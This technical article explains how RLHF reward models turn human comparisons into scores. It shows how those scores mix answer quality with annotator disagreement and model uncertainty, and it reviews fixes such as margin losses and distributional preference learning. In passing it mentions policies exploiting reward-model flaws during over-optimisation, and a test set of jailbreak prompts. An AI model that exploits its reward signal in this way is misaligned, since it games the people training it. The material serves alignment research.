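# How a reward model's uncertainty gets mixed into its estimate of quality

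## How human comparisons become a single score

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answer to a prompt with a single number. Developers train it on human judgements about which answers are better, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most people first saw its results in ChatGPT. Developers use it because much of what people want from an answer, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone, is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule.

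The RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers start with a language model that can only continue text and teach it to answer questions by training it on examples with good answers. Next, they collect comparisons between answers and train the reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce the kind of answer that scored well. In this last stage, the language model is called the "policy", the general term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions.

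### From a choice to a probability

In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert gives an example of a human comparison. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. Answer B says it comes from the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks A.

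The reward model usually learns only which answer the rater picked. Some collection forms ask raters to grade their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Meta used the grades in training Llama 2 to set the margin by which the chosen answer had to win, but dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

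Turning picks into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on ranking things by paired comparison. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j), so that a strength of 3 beats a strength of 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as exp(r) lets r be any number, positive or negative, which is what a neural network naturally outputs. The formula for the two answers about the sky is then

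P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the score gap, r_A − r_B, matters. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that an annotator picks A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, so a score of 3.7 has no meaning until there is another answer to the same prompt to set beside it.

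In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) give one set of assumptions that explains why the choice is a matter of chance and yields the formula. Every answer has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a private bias to it and picks the answer with the larger total, and the differences between those biases follow a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the 12% of annotators who pick B despite a gap of 2 are people whose bias outweighed the gap. Sun and colleagues also point out that the same formula follows if the evaluations are fixed and the noise enters when they are compared, so the data look identical under both explanations.

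Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

which is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a two-way classification. If the network scores A and B equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when A leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when B leads by 2. Each update raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a force proportional to the probability that the network currently gives to the wrong outcome. The network itself is usually a copy of the question-answering language model with one extra linear layer on top, which reads the model's internal state at the last token of the answer and outputs one number. Lambert notes that developers typically run through the preference data only once, because more passes lead to overfitting.

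The data are also much sparser than in the settings for which statisticians devised the Bradley-Terry model. Sun and colleagues compare reward modelling with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per chatbot on average. In a typical preference data set, each answer is compared with only one other answer, once. That makes N/2 comparisons for N answers, while estimating every score separately would take at least on the order of N log N. A reward model can work with fewer comparisons because it learns which features of a text go with winning and uses them to score texts that no annotator has compared with anything. Every score it gives to a new answer is therefore a prediction, and some predictions have much more data behind them than others.

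### Training the policy on the score

The policy's training has a compact objective, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, and most other accounts write in roughly this form:

maximise  E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the policy and π_ref the reference model, normally the question-answering model from which the policy started. E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the policy's answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the policy and reference behave identically and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference would rarely give. The weight β sets how strongly this drift is penalised, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*,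 explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and that it guards against mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few stereotyped kinds.

This objective has a known exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy's probability for an answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(score/β) and divided by Z(x), the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls the result a "reward-tilted reference".

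A made-up example shows how strongly the tilt depends on β. Suppose that only the two answers about the sky are possible, that the reference model gives the vague answer B four times as often as A, and that the reward model scores A higher by 2. With β = 1, the odds on A grow by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, and A's share rises from 20% to 65%. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 55 and the share is 93%. With β = 0.1, the policy practically never gives answer B. With β = 5, A's share rises only to 27%. When β is small, even a small gap has a large effect. A lead of 0.2 at β = 0.1 has the same effect as a lead of 2 at β = 1.

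Practical algorithms sample answers rather than compute the solution directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. RLOO, which Zeng and colleagues describe, draws several answers to a prompt, scores them, and subtracts from each score the average of the other scores. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. Other algorithms, of which PPO and GRPO are the best known, process the scores differently. In all of them, the reward model passes only the score to the policy.

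Most RLHF implementations still include a KL penalty as of 2026, according to the RLHF Book, but recipes for models that work through long tasks with tools are abandoning it. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up learning, and that Kimi K3's recipe has neither a penalty nor a reference model. Without the penalty, the exact solution above no longer applies, and the objective is to maximize expected reward.

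Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model because it doesn't involve training the language model. It draws n answers from the language model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. This takes n times as much work as generating a single answer. Researchers often use best-of-n as a baseline for reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling is a similar method that also fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers, usually chosen from 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

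Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. Sun and colleagues argue on grounds like this that a reward model need only rank answers correctly, and that any stretching of the scale that preserves the ranking is acceptable. This is plainly right for best-of-n. It is less so under the KL-penalised objective, where doubling every score has exactly the same effect as halving β, so the size of the gap between two scores matters as well as its sign.

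### Where learned scorers remain in use

Programs have replaced learned reward models for many tasks in mathematics and code, but learned models remain in use where no program can check the answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes how a program matches the final answer to a mathematics problem against a known solution, or executes the code written for a coding task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making a task checkable wherever possible, because a program takes little computation, returns the same score every time and has fewer flaws for a policy to exploit. It concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. Lambert also considers checkable rewards much less prone to over-optimisation, the stage at which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the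 technical report on a language model of that name, describes a system that uses rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code, model-based verifiers for science and engineering, and a learned reward model for everything else. This reward model is trained on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above, and it is generative, meaning that it writes out a judgement before giving a verdict. According to *CAMEL* (2026), a reward model that outputs only a number is fast and stable but hard to interpret, while a generative one can show its reasoning but needs more computation for every word it writes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes another current approach to open-ended tasks: a language model grades an answer against a list of explicit criteria, and the grades are combined into one number.

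### Quality, disagreement and ignorance

A reward model's score depends on how good an answer is and on two other quantities, and the three can vary independently.

Quality is the factor people usually have in mind. Of the two sentences about the sky, only A names the mechanism, and few readers would dispute that A is better.

Annotator disagreement is the spread in what different people prefer. In Lecture 8, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different language model, and asks which is better. There is no right answer, and a large group of readers might well split evenly. Asking ten thousand more people would measure the split more exactly but would not remove it. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric. Taste is only one source of disagreement. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human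 Feedback* (2025) uses a model in which an answer's utility for a given prompt can vary with the annotator's circumstances, and some annotators pick the better answer more reliably than others. The usual Bradley-Terry model is the special case where all annotators are equally reliable.

Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, comes from the reward model's lack of evidence. For example, the preference data might contain nothing in Faroese when someone asks for a summary of a Faroese tenancy agreement. Faroese lawyers might all agree on which of two summaries is correct, but the reward model would still score each one with almost no evidence. More data would help, perhaps a few hundred comparisons by people who read Faroese. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring this uncertainty, criticizes most reward models for making point estimates that leave it out.

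After enough votes on the goldfish poems, there is a lot of disagreement but hardly any model uncertainty. With the tenancy agreement summaries, there is little disagreement but a lot of model uncertainty. Neither quantity shows how good the responses are, since both poems may be charming and both summaries may be useless.

Calibration, the usual test of whether a reward model's probabilities can be trusted, is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all the pairs where the model gives one answer an 80% chance of being preferred, people should prefer that answer 80% of the time. The common measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the predictions into bins, take the absolute difference in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and average those differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.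 If the predictions in a bin average 80% but people prefer the given answer only 70% of the time, that bin is off by ten percentage points.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a reward model is useful. *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders, A against B and B against A, so a model that gave 50% for every pair would have zero error even though it couldn't distinguish better responses from worse ones. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary English questions may also be poorly calibrated on Faroese contracts.

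This suggests that, in RLHF as practised, a reward model combines quality, disagreement and ignorance in a single score, and the policy's training cannot separate them. The score gap between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other, so a gap near zero might come from equally good answers, evenly divided opinion, or a lack of relevant training data. The factor exp(score/β) is the same in every case. If so, a policy that has learned to prefer one kind of answer may have been responding to how good such answers are, how widely people agree about them, or how often they appeared in the preference data.

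## Why the score records how sure a preference is, not how large

Suppose an essay contains one misspelt word, and 99 of 100 annotators prefer a corrected copy to the original. Another revision repairs a flaw in the essay's argument that many readers had not noticed, and 60 of 100 annotators prefer it to the original. Most editors would call the argument fix the bigger improvement, but a reward model that fits these votes exactly gives the typo fix a score gap of 4.6 and the argument fix a gap of 0.4.

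### The best-fitting gap is a log-odds

Let p be the share of annotators who prefer A to B, and let d be the score gap r_A − r_B. A vote for A costs −log σ(d) and a vote for B costs −log σ(−d), so the average loss is

L(d) = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d)

The slope of L is σ(d) − p. The loss falls while σ(d) is below p and rises once σ(d) is above it, which puts the minimum at σ(d) = p, or

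d = log( p / (1 − p) )

The difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks A. For the typo it is log(99/1) = 4.6, and for the rewriting it is log(60/40) = 0.4. The size of the improvement is not part of the calculation, because the annotators reported only which version they picked.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, in general, the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the true preference probability for each pair and the probability that the scores imply. The average gives more weight to pairs that occur more often in the data. Training therefore fits preference probabilities, which the scores encode.

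The logarithm stretches the scale near certainty. Going from 50% to 60% agreement adds 0.4 to the score gap, and so does going from 99% to 99.33%. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, warn that a policy can therefore gain as much from making a near-certain preference slightly more certain as from a larger improvement near an even split. Estimation errors also grow near certainty. If a network estimates 99.5% when the truth is 99%, the gap becomes 5.3 instead of 4.6, while the same half-point error at 50% moves the gap by only 0.02. Sun and colleagues conclude from a bound on this kind of error that the answers in a comparison should be fairly close in quality.

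### When the gap does measure size

Under the assumptions Sun and colleagues use to derive the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two answers' scores is a difference in utility. The crucial assumption is that the differences between annotators' private biases follow the same distribution for every pair of answers to every prompt, so only a large difference in utility can make annotators nearly unanimous. Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons and a reasonably smooth true utility, a neural network's scores converge to the utilities up to an added constant, at least over a large part of the space of texts.

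The scale of annotators' biases varies between pairs, because people hardly differ over spelling but differ a lot over arguments. If b is that scale for a particular pair and Δu is the difference in utility, the preference probability is σ(Δu/b) and the best-fitting score gap is Δu/b. If correcting a typo raises utility by 0.46 and b = 0.1, the gap is 4.6. If rewriting an argument raises utility by 4 and b = 10, the gap is 0.4. Sun and colleagues remark that constants like b can be absorbed into the utilities. This is harmless when b is the same for all pairs, but when b varies, the score gap is the ratio of the utility difference to the noise in each pair.

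Their case for caring only about the ranking assumes that annotators identify the better answer more reliably as the difference in utility grows. The typo violates that assumption too, so even the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the rewritten essay still contains the typo. The corrected copy scores 4.6 above the original and the rewriting scores 0.4 above it, so the corrected copy outscores the rewriting by 4.2. This implies that 98.5% of annotators would choose the corrected copy over the rewriting, when perhaps most would choose the rewriting. A typical data set doesn't include that comparison, and the network learns the value of correct spelling and the value of a sound argument from separate pairs.

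Pukdee and colleagues analyse a way of collecting data that makes this especially plain. Developers can build comparisons by drawing every winner from a "good" text generator and every loser from a "bad" one. If the two draws are independent for a given prompt, the best score for an answer is

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x) )

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the good and the bad generator write it. Imagine that the good generator opens a tenth of its answers with a stock phrase, that the bad one does so once in ten thousand, and that the phrase is unrelated to the rest of the text. Opening with the phrase is then worth about 7 points, more than the typo fix, though it may do nothing for the reader.

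### Adding the model's own ignorance

So far the spread has been among annotators. Model uncertainty enters when a learner has to predict the outcome for a pair without votes. Consider an ideal learner whose belief about the true gap D is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. If it predicts that A wins with probability q, its expected loss is

−E[σ(D)] · log q − (1 − E[σ(D)]) · log(1 − q)

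This has the same form as L above, with E[σ(D)] in place of p. The best prediction is therefore q = E[σ(D)], the preference probability averaged over all the values of D the learner considers possible.

The average has no simple exact formula, but a good approximation takes three steps. The logistic curve looks much like the cumulative normal curve Φ, and giving the two the same slope at zero yields σ(z) ≈ Φ(z√(π/8)). Averaging Φ(D√(π/8)) over a normal belief gives exactly Φ(m√(π/8) / √(1 + πs²/8)). Turning Φ back into σ gives

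q ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πs²/8) )

The implied score gap is m divided by the square root. With m = 2, it is 2.0 when s = 0, about 1.7 when s = 1, 0.94 when s = 3 and 0.32 when s = 10. The predicted chance that A wins drops from 88% to 58% over the same range, although the best guess about the true gap stays at 2. When s is large, the implied gap is roughly 1.6 · m/s, which is again a ratio of size to spread. A gap of 0.94 could also come from a thoroughly studied pair on which 72% of annotators agree.

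This shrinkage pulls both positive and negative gaps toward zero. If a familiar answer with a score of 0 is the reference point, an unfamiliar answer with m = 2 and s = 3 gets 0.94, about a point lower because of uncertainty, while one with m = −2 and the same s gets −0.94, about a point higher. As a result, a familiar answer with a score of 1.2 outranks the unfamiliar answer with m = 2, and a familiar answer with a score of −1.2 ranks below the one with m = −2. Pessimism, meaning a deliberate deduction for uncertainty, would lower both unfamiliar answers, whereas shrinkage lowers an uncertain answer only when it looks better than the alternative.

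A single set of scores can't always reproduce the shrunken gaps. Suppose A and B are written in an unfamiliar style and C in a familiar one, and their expected scores are 4, 2 and 0. The only uncertainty is over the value of the unfamiliar style, with s = 3. It affects A and B equally, so the gap between them stays at 2. The gap between B and C shrinks from 2 to 0.94, and the gap between A and C from 4 to 1.88. If these gaps were differences between three fixed scores, the gap between A and C would be 2 + 0.94 = 2.94.

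According to Pukdee and colleagues, a set of preference probabilities fits one score per answer if and only if the odds for each pair equal the ratio of two positive numbers, one belonging to each answer. When this condition fails, minimising the loss produces the nearest compromise. If the three pairs here occur equally often, the fitted score gaps are about 1.6 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 2.35 for A over C. Uncertainty about the style has reduced the gap between A and B by a fifth, even though that gap was never in doubt.

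### What a network needs in order to shrink

An ordinary reward model does not explicitly represent an answer's quality with a mean and a standard deviation. It can still learn to shrink the score gap between uncertain answers if the training data contain many unfamiliar-looking pairs. For example, if the network's extrapolation gives the favoured answer a lead of 2 on a thousand such pairs, but that answer wins only 72% of the time, the average loss is 0.69, almost the same as if the network scored both answers equally. Cutting the lead to 0.94 lowers the loss to 0.59. Gradient descent can find this improvement if the network's internal state distinguishes the unfamiliar pairs from the familiar ones. The shrinkage carries over correctly to new cases only if the internal state also distinguishes them as unfamiliar and the network's probabilities remain calibrated there.

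Where there are no data, the loss doesn't favour any particular gap between two answers' scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep-learning theory, describes the inference from pairwise labels to rewards as underdetermined outside the data's coverage. The recovery theorem of Pukdee and colleagues likewise covers only pairs that the data-collection process can produce. Suppose every training answer has between zero and four citations, and each citation adds half a point. A network that continues this line beyond four citations gives an answer with 30 citations a lead of 15 over one with none, while a network that levels off after four gives it a lead of 2. Both have the same training loss. A Bayesian learner would account for both possibilities, so its s would be large. Maximum likelihood returns one set of weights, and nothing requires the lead it predicts to shrink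 to reflect the uncertainty.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary training tends to widen the gaps between scores. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) tracked the internal states from which reward models of about three billion parameters compute their scores. The overall length of the final layer's weights barely changed during training, but the distance between the internal states for the chosen and rejected answers kept growing, and a minority of pairs moved especially far apart. They liken this to the overconfidence of image and text classifiers, whose outputs also grow in magnitude as training continues.

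Hong and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the square of the average score in each training batch. They trained reward models on answers from 17 language models and tested them on new prompts, on answers from four other models, and on both together. The penalised reward models agreed better with the reference judge, which was itself a reward model. These tests measured ranking, so they don't show whether the gaps between scores shrank where there was little evidence. The formula doesn't guarantee that either, because scores of +10 and −10 average to zero and incur no penalty.

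### Unanimous labels and infinite gaps

When p = 1, the slope of the loss is σ(d) − 1, which is negative for every finite gap d, so a larger gap always fits better and the best-fitting gap is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that in the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, an infinite gap gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty therefore fails to constrain the policy where preferences look most certain.

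Preferences can easily look certain when they aren't. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all pick A about half the time. Most preference data sets record only one pick per pair, so every pair is unanimous. Fitting each pair separately would give an infinite gap between the two scores.

Real reward models have finite scores because all the pairs share the same weights, and because developers regularise the network and stop training early. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial to keeping the policy close to its reference policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, lacks that protection.

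But underfitting is a crude way to measure evidence. A learner that starts by treating every value of p as equally likely will predict the same result with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n unanimous votes. Its score gap is log(n + 1), which grows with the number of votes, from 0.69 after one to 2.3 after nine and 4.6 after ninety-eight. An underfitted network's gap depends instead on the learning rate, the length of training and which other pairs resemble this one.

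Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose replacing the log-odds with the preference probability itself, in a method called identity preference optimisation (IPO). No reward can then exceed 1, and the KL penalty still has an effect when labels are unanimous. In the essay example, the typo fix gets a reward of 0.99 and the rewriting gets 0.60. Measured from an even split, the first is about five times the second, compared with eleven times for the log-odds. IPO therefore removes infinite rewards and some of the stretching, but agreement still determines which edit scores higher.

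### Recording how strong a preference is

A direct way to get size into the score is to ask annotators how much better one answer is than the other. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five annotators grade most pairs as "slightly better", "better" or "much better", which they coded as m = 1, 2 or 3. The grades seem to carry information about size, since they correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the helpfulness ratings that annotators gave the two answers separately.

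Wang and colleagues then compared three losses. The regular Bradley-Terry loss ignores m. The margin loss, from Llama 2, subtracts m from the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one. The scaled loss multiplies the regular loss by m, which the researchers liken to sampling pairs with a larger m more often.

The table shows how each loss affects the gap in the essay example. It assumes that all votes on the typo have strength 1, votes for the rewriting have strength 3 and votes against it have strength 1. Each gap is the value of d that minimises the average loss under these assumptions. The last two columns give the accuracies that Wang and colleagues measured on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with a known better answer. The first of these columns is for networks trained from a general chat model, and the second is for networks first trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

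| Loss for one vote (d = lead of the chosen answer) | Gap for typo fix | Gap for rewriting | Accuracy from chat model | Accuracy after rating training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular: −log σ(d) | 4.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin: −log σ(d − m) | 5.6 | 2.4 | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled: −m · log σ(d) | 4.6 | 1.5 | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Both repairs bring the rewriting's score closer to the typo fix's, but neither puts it ahead. The gap that minimizes the scaled loss is the ordinary log-odds plus log(m_for/m_against), where m_for and m_against are the strengths of the votes on each side. If everyone who votes on a pair reports the same strength, that term is zero and the gap is unchanged. The margin loss changes the gap more, but unanimous labels still push it to infinity. Recording preference strength therefore restores some of the missing information about size, but it doesn't remove annotator agreement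 from the score or address model uncertainty.

The accuracies are weak evidence on this question. RewardBench checks only whether the better answer scores higher, so a reward model could get the size of every gap wrong and still score 100%. Before training, Wang and colleagues also discarded the 22% of samples whose grades averaged near zero, which removed many of the split votes that would have been the hardest test of the losses. When they used the three losses in DPO, the policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, with an uncertainty of nearly three points either way.

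In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried the same losses on two smaller models and a larger, noisier collection of preferences. The margin loss lowered RewardBench accuracy by about a point on both models. The scaled loss raised it by 0.3 points on one and lowered it by 0.4 on the other. The researchers suspect that the models overfit to noisy grades.

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) takes the margin from the model instead of from people. Its reward model for role-play can also generate text, and the margin for a pair is the difference between how well the model predicts the chosen answer and how well it predicts the rejected one. The researchers interpret this difference as the model's confidence in the label. The method ranked role-play answers 13% better than ordinary Bradley-Terry training. It requires a wider gap between the two scores when the model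 is more confident, so it builds confidence into the score by design.

Training on ratings avoids the log-odds. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average rating. Wang and colleagues trained a network only on helpfulness ratings, and it reached 93.0 on RewardBench, slightly above the scaled loss without rating training. Its scores typically stay within the ratings' 0-to-4 range, whereas the scores of their best Bradley-Terry model ran from −33.5 to 2.65 on the benchmark. But ratings are less fine-grained than preferences. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. An average rating also doesn't show how much individual ratings differ or, like a Bradley-Terry score, how much data supports the prediction.

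### Softening labels and evening out updates

Label smoothing replaces the certainty of a recorded pick with a fixed probability such as 95%. The best gap under unanimous labels is then log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, instead of infinity. The gap for the typo fix drops from 4.6 to 2.8, and the gap for the rewriting drops from 0.41 to 0.36. However, the same ceiling applies to a pair with one vote as to a pair with a hundred. Developers who have several votes per pair can use the actual share as the label, so that three votes out of four give a target of 75% and a gap of 1.1. This represents disagreement accurately, but it also makes the score depend on that disagreement. Xie and colleagues found that label smoothing reduced RewardBench accuracy on both models they tested, from 72.3 to 70.0 and from 75.2 to 74.4.

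Xie and colleagues' own fix, NormBT, addresses an influence on the gap that is unrelated to people's preferences. The size of the update from a pair depends on the prediction error, 1 − σ(d), and on the distance between the network's internal representations of the two answers. If one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies, their representations are far apart and the update is large. If two programs differ by one faulty line, their representations are nearly the same and the update is small, even when the network ranks them wrongly. NormBT divides each pair's loss by this distance and multiplies it by a running average of the distances, which keeps the overall scale steady.

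NormBT raised average RewardBench accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points in all four combinations of model and data set. Most of the gain came from reasoning, where the better and worse answers tend to look alike. Accuracy there rose by 3 to 8 points. NormBT also improved best-of-n selection with up to 402 candidates, as judged by a larger reward model.

In the essay example, correcting one word barely changes the text's representation, so ordinary training on a limited number of pairs will probably leave the score gap for the typo fix well below its theoretical 4.6. NormBT strengthens the updates from such pairs. It weights votes for and against the same answer equally, so the best-fitting gap for each pair is still the log-odds. It removes the accidental influence of how differently the network represents two answers, which should bring the score closer to a pure record of how many people agree.

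## What happens to the score when annotators disagree

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developers ask users which answers they prefer, including some that explain the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and prefer other information, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of advice they depend on.

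Siththaranjan and colleagues call the users' income "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's votes but isn't part of the reward model's input. An annotator's identity, mood or reading of the instructions can be hidden context too. When annotators want different things, fitting one score to all their votes implicitly applies a voting rule, which the researchers identified.

### Ranking by average wins

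They assume unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often, and a separate score for each answer. Let p(a, c) be the share of people who prefer answer a to answer c. Leaving regularisation aside, the loss reaches its minimum when, for every answer a,

Σ_c σ(r_a − r_c) = Σ_c p(a, c)

where both sums run over all the other answers. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it must also have more actual wins. The scores therefore rank answers by their average chance of beating another answer, which voting theorists call the Borda count. With only two answers, the equation reduces to the log-odds rule for a single pair.

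Made-up values for the college chatbot show how this ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility. A fifth of the students are poor and find the grant explanation extremely useful, while the rest have no use for it. All the students find a guide to application deadlines moderately useful and a pep talk slightly useful. The Borda count follows the researchers' definition, which adds one half for comparing each answer with itself.

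| Answer | Utility to poorer 20% | Utility to other 80% | Average utility | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant explanation | 20 | 0 | 4 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Deadline guide | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.77 | 2.6 |
| Pep talk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.7 |

The grant explanation has the highest average utility and the lowest score. It beats each rival only among the poorer students, and their votes would be the same if it were worth 4 to them instead of 20. The scores also don't match the votes. They imply that 93% of students prefer the deadline guide to the grant explanation, but only 80% do. They also imply that 87% prefer the deadline guide to the pep talk, but all of them do.

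Majority support for the better answer in every pair doesn't guarantee the right ranking either. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value answer a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer b is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the rest, and everyone values answer c at 2. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair most people prefer the answer with the higher average. Yet b has a Borda count of 0.60 and a has only 0.57, because 90% of people prefer b to c. Without c in the data, a would rank first, since 60% of people prefer it to b.

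This gives annotators a reason to lie. If a third of those who favour a falsely voted for c over b, b's count would drop to 0.53 and a would rank first.

No method of fitting the votes can always recover average utility, because different average utilities can produce the same votes. Suppose that answer a is worth 0 to every annotator, and that answer b is worth 3 to half of them and −1 to the others. The vote splits evenly, although b is better on average. If b is instead worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the others, the vote still splits evenly, but b is worse on average.

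Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking matches average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer, much as Sun and colleagues assumed in deriving the Bradley-Terry formula. They don't claim that average utility is always the better goal, since it can let a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. The Borda result is exact only when every pair of answers appears equally often. In a typical preference data set, where each answer is compared with just one other, the scores only tend to follow it.

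### Learning a spread of utilities

Their proposed repair, distributional preference learning, replaces the score with a distribution over the utilities that different people might assign to an answer. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s. Its loss when an annotator prefers A to B is

−log Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. The other version outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced utility values. In both, the spread is meant to represent annotator disagreement and other hidden context, not model uncertainty.

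The researchers tested the method on an artificial problem in which each option is a number between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 has a utility equal to its number, while an option of 0.8 or more has a utility of either twice its number or zero, with equal probability. An option at 0.9 has an average utility of 0.9 but wins only half its comparisons, while one at 0.7 wins 80% of them. Ordinary preference learning scored options by how often they won, as the theory predicts, and the distributional models gave the options above 0.8 a wide spread of scores.

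For a test on language, the researchers used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the prompt usually indicated which standard applied, leaving little context hidden from a reward model. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 applied the same standard as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

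The reward models were trained from the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. In each pair, one answer was safe and the other complied with the harmful request. The table shows how often the harmful answer scored higher, and the models' accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The cautious rule scores an answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which for a normal distribution is μ − 2.33s.

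| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, scored by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious rule | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten utility values, scored by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
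| Ten utility values, cautious rule | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious rule works because a harmful answer can be very good by one standard and very bad by the other. One prompt was a request for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-spread model gave the article a higher mean than a refusal but also a wider spread, so the article's 1st percentile was lower.

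Replacing the score with a distribution did not improve safety by itself. When judged by their means, both distributional models favoured harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did. Applying the cautious rule to the ten-value model reduced failures to 25 of the 187 pairs, a large improvement on the ordinary model's 47. However, the test was small, and the researchers created much of the disagreement themselves. They also only compared scores for existing answers and did not train a policy on them.

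### How often annotators split, and over what

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement that arose without such relabelling. Public preference data sets had usually contained either one vote per pair or a single label summarising several, so outsiders could not see how annotators had disagreed. The researchers released the individual judgements from two such data sets, with help from the people who had built them.

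MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators compared each pair and reported a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge.

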